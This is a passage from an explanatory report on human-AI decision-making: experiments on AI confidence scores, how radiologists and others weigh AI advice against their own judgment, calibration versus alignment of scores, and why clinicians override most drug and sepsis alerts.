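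A more recent comparison also found no benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 48 people answered medical questions with a language model that displayed one overall confidence score, and another 48 used the same model without a score. The group with the score got 61.7% right and the group without it got 65.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the score agreed with the model less when it was right (77%, compared with 83%) and slightly more when it was wrong (55%, compared with 52%). If these differences are real, the score made people worse at judging when to agree with the model.

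The confidence scores were probably poor. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, to state its own confidence, and they deliberately left the scores unadjusted to test what such models really produce. Better scores might help users more.

One experiment did find an improvement. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of display, with 18 people per display, on questions about meal planning for people with diabetes. Accuracy rose significantly among those who saw the AI's confidence next to their own. But everyone answered each question three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with the added display. People may improve on a third attempt just because they have had longer to think. The paper is also inconsistent about visual explanations, reporting both a significant and a non-significant effect on accuracy.

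These experiments are all too small to rule out a gain of two or three points, which is about the gain expected from the arithmetic when the AI is moderately better than the people it advises. But they are evidence that adding a score won't reliably produce a large improvement.

### The effect on people's own confidence

A confidence score can change how sure people are of themselves, even when their answers get no better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw the overall score were slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25). The uncertainty band also made hospital staff less confident, and Rollwagen and colleagues did not significantly restore that confidence by adding a display of how well past forecasts had done. How confident staff felt had no significant link to how well they did the task.

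The AI's stated confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Some of this difference may be because the AI tends to be certain about easy questions. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that over 120 decisions, people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the AI's stated confidence. The drift weakened but did not disappear when they went back to deciding alone. It was also weaker in people who learned straight away whether each answer was right.

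Some organisations ask reviewers how sure they are, for example to decide which cases need a second opinion. If reviewers partly copy the AI's confidence, the organisation is counting the same evidence twice.

### When the AI accuses someone

People don't always follow a confident AI more closely. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each read ten written statements about events such as a car accident or a stay in hospital. Half of the statements contained lies. A fictitious lie detector rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants rated it on the same scale. The detector was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% of the time for others.

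When the detector labelled a statement a lie, people's ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's, compared with only 5 points closer to "lie" when it labelled a statement true. The higher the detector's confidence that a statement was a lie, the more people's ratings differed from the detector's.

Part of this comes from how Loconte and colleagues measured departure. If the detector rates a statement −45 and a person rates it −20, they are 25 points apart, although both ratings mean the statement is a lie. If the detector's rating is −5 instead, they are only 15 points apart. Extreme ratings therefore leave more room for distance. But the same applies to confident ratings that a statement is truthful, and for those the gap did not grow significantly with confidence. So people do seem to have been especially reluctant to accept confident accusations of lying.

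This reluctance made people with the better detector less accurate. The detector's ratings separated lies from true statements with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the participants' ratings. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and don't want to accuse someone falsely. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also deviated more from its ratings. Everyone saw the detector's confidence, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have done better without seeing it.

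The police officers who arrested people because of a face-recognition match behaved very differently from the participants in the lie-detection experiment, perhaps because the officers were looking for a suspect. The participants had no such goal, and Loconte and colleagues didn't pay them for being right. How people respond to a score may depend on what they have to do if they believe it.

### When following a score pays

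With that exception, people in most of these experiments relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. They did this even when the scores were ten points off or the labels were close to worthless. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how good the scores are and how well the reviewer does without the AI.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of its high-scoring cases and 60% of its low-scoring ones, with equal numbers of each. Showing the score raises the rate at which reviewers switch to the AI's answer by 20 points on high-scoring cases and lowers it by 20 points on low-scoring ones. A beginner who would get 75% of the high-scoring cases and 55% of the low-scoring ones right alone gains 4 points of accuracy on the first group and loses 1 on the second, for an overall gain of 1.5 points. A specialist who would get 85% and 80% right alone gains 2 points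 on the high-scoring cases and 4 on the low-scoring ones, for an overall gain of 3 points.

The AI in this example is a better judge than the beginner in both kinds of case, so the beginner would be more accurate following it every time and doesn't need the score. The specialist needs the score because low scores mark the cases where their own judgment is better. The call workers in Allegheny County may have been in a similar position to the specialist, since they could read family records and the risk score was sometimes wrong.

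*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 experimental results, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations, but when people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. These figures cover experiments with and without confidence scores, so they don't show the effect of adding a score, but they suggest that a reviewer's own skill matters a great deal.

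A low score can also help by prompting the reviewer to look for more evidence, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* provides weak evidence of this. People who saw no score reported using a web search on 57% of the questions the model got wrong and 48% of those it got right. For people who saw the overall score, the figures were 53% and 38%. The score may have reduced unnecessary searches, but it doesn't seem to have led people to check more of the model's mistakes.

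## How much weight reviewers give a score against their own judgment

A reviewer who sees an AI's score usually has their own opinion, and the decision depends on how they combine the two. Probability theory has a standard rule for this, which uses odds. The odds of a disease are the chance that the patient has it divided by the chance that they don't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a signal that is nine times more likely in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. Counting patients gives the same answer. Say the AI gives the signal for 45% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. Of 100 patients whom the doctor puts at 20%, 20 have the disease, and 9 of them get the signal. Of the 80 without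 the disease, 4 get the signal. So 9 of the 13 patients with the signal, or 69%, have the disease.

Screens usually show the probability of disease and rarely show how much the AI's result has changed the odds. To work that out, the reviewer has to compare the probability with how common the disease is. If 10% of patients have the disease, the odds before any test are 1 to 9. A well-calibrated AI that displays 50% has raised them to 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. The 50% is strong evidence of disease in this case, though a reviewer may take it as no evidence either way.

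### Under-weighting and double counting

People often depart from the rule. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how with an equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight the reviewer gives the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they give their own opinion. (In Li and Steyvers's equation, b stood for general trust in the AI.) The standard rule sets both to 1. A reviewer under-weights the AI when b is smaller than d and over-weights it when b is larger.

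With illustrative values of b = 0.5 and d = 1, the factor of nine counts only as its square root, three. The doctor who started at odds of 1 to 4 moves to 3 to 4, or 43%, well short of 69%.

But 69% is right only if the AI's evidence is new to the doctor. Both looked at the same X-ray, and the shadow that raised the AI's score may be the one that led the doctor to say 20%. The AI's signal might then justify only doubling the doctor's odds, from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. A doctor who treats the signal as independent evidence counts the shadow twice and ends up at 69%. Even the doctor who gives the AI half weight ends up too high, at 43%.

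Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation. Correlation neglect does more damage than under-weighting. Agarwal and colleagues show that a reviewer whose only fault is under-weighting the AI never makes worse decisions because of seeing its output, since they adjust in the right direction, but not far enough. A reviewer who double counts can adjust too far, or even in the wrong direction.

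### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists and the X-rays of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with the AI's help and some without it, and saw the patient's clinical history for only some of them. In part of the experiment, radiologists read the same X-ray both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how much the AI changed their assessments.

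The AI was CheXpert, a model published in 2019 that uses only the image. It displayed a probability for each condition, with numbers near 50% indicating the most uncertainty. Newer programs may be more accurate, but the experiment is mainly evidence about how experts combine a second opinion with their own. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference answers. A condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the specialists.

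The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so using both could improve accuracy. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average distance between theirs and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the right answers.

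The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists' estimates improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but when it was unsure, their estimates got worse and they made more wrong decisions. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Variation between readings may explain part of this last pattern, since a radiologist who gives an unusually low number for an X-ray will tend to give a higher one the next time they read it. Sorting the cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem.

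Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the equation to find out which mistakes the radiologists were making. Each version was based on a different assumption about overlapping evidence.

| Assumption about how radiologists treat the AI's evidence | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| They allow for overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
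| They allow for overlap across all the patient's conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits by far the best, so the radiologists seem to have made both mistakes. They treated the AI's evidence as independent and gave it about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence should get.

The two mistakes can offset each other. With these weights, the doctor in the example moves from 20% to 34%, almost exactly the right answer of 33%, but only by luck. In other cases the mistakes don't cancel. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI analyzes the same shadow and displays 30%, for a disease that 10% of patients have. A radiologist who treats the AI's number as new evidence raises her estimate because 30% is well above 10%, and with the estimated weights she moves to 59%. But the AI's number is based on the same shadow and is lower than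 hers, so the right answer may well be below 50%.

The researchers estimated that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's evidence should have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from what it would imply if it were independent of the radiologist's own judgment. In those cases, seeing the AI's output raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the evidence pointed the same way as independence implies and was at least as strong, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it pointed the same way but was weaker, and the average error rose by 0.032.

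Other explanations fit less well. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, whereas fear of being sued might make them willing only to raise estimates. Dislike of the AI is also an unlikely cause, because only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The weights are less certain than the flat average. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they assumed that the probabilities a radiologist entered capture everything relevant that the radiologist and the AI had both seen in the image. If a radiologist noticed something those numbers don't reflect, the estimate of the overlap will be off. The weights also describe a typical participant, but individuals varied a good deal, and 48% of the radiologists improved when they had the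 AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

### Whether other reviewers under-weight the AI

People with no special training also seem to give language models too little weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalysed an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They answered alone, stated their confidence, saw a language model's response, and answered again. They gave the model 0.285 times the weight they should have, close to the radiologists' figure.

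The model's help raised people's accuracy from 61% to 82%. But people who worked with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone would have got 88.4%. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they took its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the person's confidence against the model's accuracy took it 92% of the time and was right 2.6 percentage points more often than the people were.

With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the people. Kong and colleagues think people did better because they could read and judge the model's reasoning, while the rule had only two numbers. The estimated weight has a similar weakness. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model answered each question correctly over as many as 50 runs, which participants never saw. Someone who can't tell the model's reliable answers from its unreliable ones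 will seem to give the AI's evidence too little weight, even if they use what they know sensibly.

Double counting mattered less here because people and the models shared little evidence. Kong and colleagues estimate that people already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. The data rule out the possibility that people ignore this overlap completely, but can't show how much of it they allow for.

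Their theory implies that a programme that teaches reviewers to trust the AI more could lower their accuracy if the AI mostly repeats what they already know. For example, if a reviewer already has 90% of the AI's evidence and ignores this overlap altogether, giving the AI full weight makes their decisions worse whenever its evidence is less than 80% as informative as their own. If they give it half weight, that happens only below 60%.

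Some people give AI advice too much weight rather than too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment in which knowing only that advice came from an AI could make people over-rely on it in risky decisions. The beginners judging moles in Cao and colleagues' experiment also gave up many right answers. Experts may have more reason to keep their first opinion, but these studies differ in too many ways to show that expertise explains the difference in how much weight people gave the advice.

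The weight can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots and others almost none.

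This could mean that radiologists had learned the AI was reliable or had stopped checking it carefully. The death rate did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. Follow-up scans are also hard to interpret. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

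### How confidence in oneself affects the weight

Under Bayes' rule, a confident reviewer should change their mind less often. If the AI's score multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by nine, a reviewer who starts at 50% moves to 90%, but one who starts at 2% moves only to about 16%. The second reviewer will probably keep the same diagnosis, even though both gave the score full weight. This is sensible as long as the reviewer's confidence matches their accuracy.

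People are more likely to keep their own answer when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants had answered differently from the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. For example, someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would switch about 37% of the time at 3 and 25% at 4. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the result was not just due to confident people being right more often. However, the group was small, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

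Self-confidence also affects whether people ask for help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could choose to see a plan written by a language model. They asked for the plan more often when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI.

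In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people saw the AI's plans. Those who saw them became more confident in both the AI and themselves. But the researchers had removed an important step from each plan, and people who relied on the plans tended not to notice. An organisation that wants to know how sure a reviewer is should therefore ask before the reviewer sees the AI's output.

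If people weigh the AI against their own confidence, those who judge their own accuracy well should gain more from it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this on the 227 radiologists from the X-ray experiment. Martin used 15 kinds of finding and counted any probability above 50% as a diagnosis. With this method, average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

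Martin measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy when they worked alone. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about half a percentage point more from the AI, which is as large as the average gain. But the link was weaker and could be due to chance in several alternative analyses, including one that measured calibration in ten bands of confidence. The link is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that training radiologists to judge themselves better would help.

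Ma and colleagues came closer to testing that in their census experiments, where they tried to bring some participants' self-confidence into line with their accuracy. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, while those of participants without this help were not. However, their first answers were already 78% right, compared with 75% for the AI, so they had part of this advantage before they saw any advice.

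### When a calibrated score doesn't fit the reviewer

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead a reviewer who responds to it sensibly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this mathematically in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They started from a puzzling earlier finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones.

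A made-up example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI assess 200 patients, and the AI displays either 40% or 60% as each patient's chance of disease. The table gives the number of patients who have the disease.

| | AI displays 40% | AI displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans towards "no disease" | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Doctor leans towards "disease" | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients in the first column have the disease and 60 of the 100 in the second. The doctor's leaning is also informative, since there are 45 cases of disease in the first row and 55 in the second. But among patients the doctor leans towards diagnosing with the disease, those with a higher AI score are less likely to have it. This could happen if a harmless old scar tends to raise both the AI's score and the doctor's suspicion, while the doctor's other suspicions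 come from symptoms that aren't in the AI's data.

The best policy is to treat a patient when exactly one of the two opinions indicates concern. This gives the right decision for 150 of the 200 patients, but no sensible doctor would think of it. For a doctor who becomes more willing to treat as either opinion indicates greater concern, the best policy is to treat everyone except the patients in the top left cell, which is right for 140.

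Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property alignment. If h is the reviewer's confidence that the disease is present and s is the AI's score, then a score is perfectly aligned when

P(disease | h, s) ≤ P(disease | h′, s′) whenever h ≤ h′ and s ≤ s′

Disease must never become less likely as both opinions get stronger. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the example it is 0.40, because 80% of the patients in the top right cell have the disease but only 40% of those in the bottom right cell do.

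The remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. The AI in the example would then display 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on the cell, and a doctor who treats every patient with a score above 50% would get 150 right. This requires the doctor to state an opinion first and the hospital to have past outcomes for every level of confidence. Two doctors who disagree about an X-ray would also see different scores for it, which may be hard to explain to them.

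### Tests of the theory

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first analysed existing data from 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, city photographs and census records with the help of AI scores. People shifted their judgments towards the AI's as its score rose, whether or not the scores were aligned. Their judgments after seeing the score separated right from wrong better than the AI's did only in the city task, where alignment was best.

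The other tasks fit the theory less well. The largest alignment error was 0.06 for the paintings and 0.30 for the census records, so by the theory people should have made worse use of the AI on the census task. But their AUROC there was almost the same as the AI's (0.799 and 0.800), while on the paintings it was clearly lower than the AI's (0.820 and 0.867). The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only four tasks that differ in many ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also ask for caution.

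*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card-game experiment. In each round, people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. In total, 703 people took part, including about 300 whose games were used only to adjust the AI's probabilities for one of the groups.

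In three of the groups, the AI's scores were perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the badly aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's score indicated, and too many when it had fewer. People who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned group.

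That gap is large, but the groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards chosen in the same misleading way as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's scores for each level of human confidence. This cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. People then made the better final guess only about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad. The evidence for this increase was strong for people who started with the better guess and weak for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer adjustment to help more, but haven't shown this.

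Alignment might matter more over time, because it makes the right policy simpler to learn. With 4 levels of human confidence and 13 possible scores, a reviewer without alignment may have to learn separately what to do in 52 situations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only one cut-off score for each of the 4 levels. Let H be the number of confidence levels, S the number of possible scores and T the number of decisions. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show that, in the worst case, the total loss from not knowing the best policy grows at least as fast as √(H × S × T). With perfect alignment, a learning method can keep this loss from growing faster than √(H × T × log T), however many scores there are.

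They checked this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-off scores learned faster than one that treated every situation separately, except on the census task. No one has yet tested whether people would learn faster too, and the algorithms had an advantage because they were given the right answer after every decision.

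A confidence score that suits the decision at hand may not be the best one for teaching. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), beginners practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. Different groups saw the AI's confidence in different forms. The form that best matched the AI's accuracy was not necessarily the one that best taught people to judge their own accuracy.

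## Why most alerts are dismissed

Doctors dismiss most of the alerts they see in hospitals, where researchers have counted responses to alerts for more than twenty years. They do so even though an alert appears only when software has found a possible problem, while a confidence score usually comes with every output.

These alerts appear while a doctor is prescribing in computerized physician order entry (CPOE) software. The software compares the order with the patient's record and warns of an allergy, for example, or of a second drug that reacts badly with the first. *Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE*, van der Sijs's review of studies published up to 2004, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of most kinds of alert. The main exception was serious overdose warnings, which they overrode about a quarter of the time.

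Override rates have stayed high since then. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) report override rates above 90% for some drug-allergy alerts. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs, and staff overrode 95% of the alerts. Inpatient orders set off more than three alerts per drug.

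Most such software follows fixed rules. For example, if a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, any order for a related antibiotic might trigger a warning. These warnings are only as accurate as the record. Légat and colleagues describe a group of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance although a skin test had been negative. Of 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their record without good reason.

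A learned model can use many facts about a patient at once, so override rates for rule-based alerts don't predict how people will respond to its alerts. But it also has to find rare problems without raising too many false alarms, and someone still has to spend time checking each alert.

### When an alert is worth checking

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs. It raises 40 real alerts and 95 false ones, so its alert precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

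Now suppose the developer improves the AI so that only 5 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, but leaves the monitor as it was. The monitor raises 4 real alerts and about 100 false ones, and its precision falls to 4%. If r is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of errors the monitor catches and f the share of right outputs it flags, then

precision = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1% to get back to 30% precision. So as the AI makes fewer errors, a larger share of its monitor's alerts are false, unless the monitor improves too.

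Checking an alert pays when

precision × loss avoided > cost of a check

The loss avoided is the average saving from checking a real alert, including checks that miss the problem. A five-minute check is worthwhile at 30% precision if the loss avoided is more than about 17 minutes' worth of trouble. At 4% precision, it has to be more than two hours' worth, so checking is clearly worthwhile for an alert about a fatal drug reaction but not for one about a formatting mistake in a report.

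This rule treats all alerts alike, but a doctor who knows that a patient has taken a drug safely for years can dismiss an alert about it at a glance and save her time for the others. The rule also adds together the doctor's time and the harm to the patient, although the two fall on different people. A doctor in a hurry may therefore dismiss alerts that are worth checking.

Security analysts, who watch computer networks for intruders, face an extreme version of the problem because attacks are so rare. Suppose their software examines a million logins a day, of which 10 are break-ins. If it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate logins, it raises about 1,008 alerts, and fewer than 1% are real. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 84 hours to check, which is more than even a conscientious team of five could do in a day.

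### How many overrides are mistakes

Low precision gives people a sensible reason to dismiss alerts. People may also dismiss alerts because too many arrive at once, or because they have seen the same one so often that they no longer respond to it. The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can deal with poor alerts by improving the rules that trigger them, but if doctors have stopped noticing a good alert, it may need to change how the alert looks.

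Researchers can distinguish sensible dismissal from inattention by having experts read the patients' records and judge each override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such judgments. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. It was usually high for allergy alerts and for warnings that a patient was already taking the same drug. For drug interaction alerts, the figures from three studies in intensive care were 0%, 82% and 84%. Doctors' judgment is unlikely to have varied that much, so the studies probably differed in their alerts or in what the experts counted as appropriate.

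Even clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care clinicians with the highest override rates. About 68% were appropriate, even though many unimportant warnings had already been removed from the system. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

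Clinicians also seem to use what they know about the patient. According to *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that they accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. Overriding the alert is reasonable if the patient had taken the same combination without trouble. But Van der Sijs cites a survey in which 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

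Harm after an override is uncommon. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, patients had an adverse event after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Even 0.8% would be a lot of patients in a hospital with millions of overrides.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed whether alerts in a Seoul emergency department, and doctors' responses to them, were appropriate. The alerts were passive, so doctors could carry on without clicking anything. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 of the alerts.

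| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the patient (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Not relevant (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Only 7% of the alerts were relevant. Doctors overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 54% of the relevant ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The reviewers judged 92% of all responses appropriate, but a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately about 93% of the time. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence that doctors are paying attention to the alerts.

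Park and colleagues chose alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so precision was probably higher for other drugs. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and even less on which responses were right.

The study also shows that a log can severely undercount overrides. The software recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as followed, because the doctor removed the order, and the other 200 as overridden. But in many of the 182 cases, the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. The reviewers counted 355 overrides in total, so at least 155 of the alerts logged as followed were really overrides.

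### Overload and repetition

People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", but few define it precisely. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one that gave a way to measure fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as its measure, which can't show whether anyone has stopped responding to them. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate.

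Ray and colleagues propose a better way to measure fatigue, as a lasting drop in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. A doctor who learns to ignore only the false alerts would not count as fatigued, because her responses have become more appropriate. Nobody has tested the measure yet.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined whether clinicians dismiss alerts because of overload or repetition. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders about care, such as vaccinations that were due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

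If overload causes clinicians to dismiss alerts, those with more work, more complicated patients or more alerts should accept a smaller share of the alerts they see. Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and a clinician's number of patients or visits. But for each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, which would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

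Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders and found that responses to only one of them peaked early and then declined. That pattern would be expected if repetition wears people down, but this reminder was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results fit overload, but the results also fit sensible dismissal. There were more than a million alerts, too many for the researchers to read and judge for usefulness, so they treated repeats as a sign of a poor alert. A clinician who has already considered a reminder and decided against it has good reason to dismiss it the next time. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which goes against overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects some unmeasured difference between patients.

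The drug warnings add little evidence, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and doctors 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Poor alerts can't fully explain the low rates if two professions in the same clinics respond so differently.

The test of repetition was also small, and these clinicians typically received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped responding long before they saw the six new ones. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repetition may therefore reduce responses to some alerts.

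Better evidence of overload comes from studies that measured mistakes instead of acceptance. Ancker and colleagues describe a review of patient records in which the number of unimportant alerts arriving at the same time was the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides. They also describe a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

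Hospitals often try to reduce fatigue by removing poor alerts. In one case that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists were no more attentive than before. If they originally overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. Removing the alerts would still save them time. To know whether it also made them more attentive, the hospital would need to compare how often they acted on relevant alerts before and after.

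### The cry wolf effect

After many false alarms, people may ignore a real one. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a well-established finding in research on how people work with machines. False alarms make people respond less and may also make them do worse at the task the alarms interrupt.

One possible reason is probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as turn out to be real. This is usually a poor policy. With the monitor whose 135 alerts include 40 real ones, a reviewer who can't tell which are real and checks 30% of the alerts will check about 40 and find about 12 errors. She should check all 135 and find all 40 errors if checking an alert is worth the time, and check none if it isn't. Checking some of them makes sense only if she lacks time for the rest or can tell which alerts are more likely to be real.

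Ancker and colleagues suggest that the clinicians they studied may have been matching probabilities, but they couldn't test this because they didn't know which alerts were real. The override rate can't settle this either because, like an approval rate, it doesn't show whether people picked out the right cases.

### Sepsis alerts from learned models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a medical records company, that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It raises an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. In 2022 Epic replaced its original model, which had performed poorly in outside tests, with a more accurate one.

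Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. The model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). But a smaller share of flagged patients developed sepsis in Cleveland (20%, compared with 26% in Oregon), because sepsis was less common there (1.8% of patients, compared with 6.4%).

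These figures count each patient once, but staff may see several alerts for the same patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 of these scores to find one that was right.

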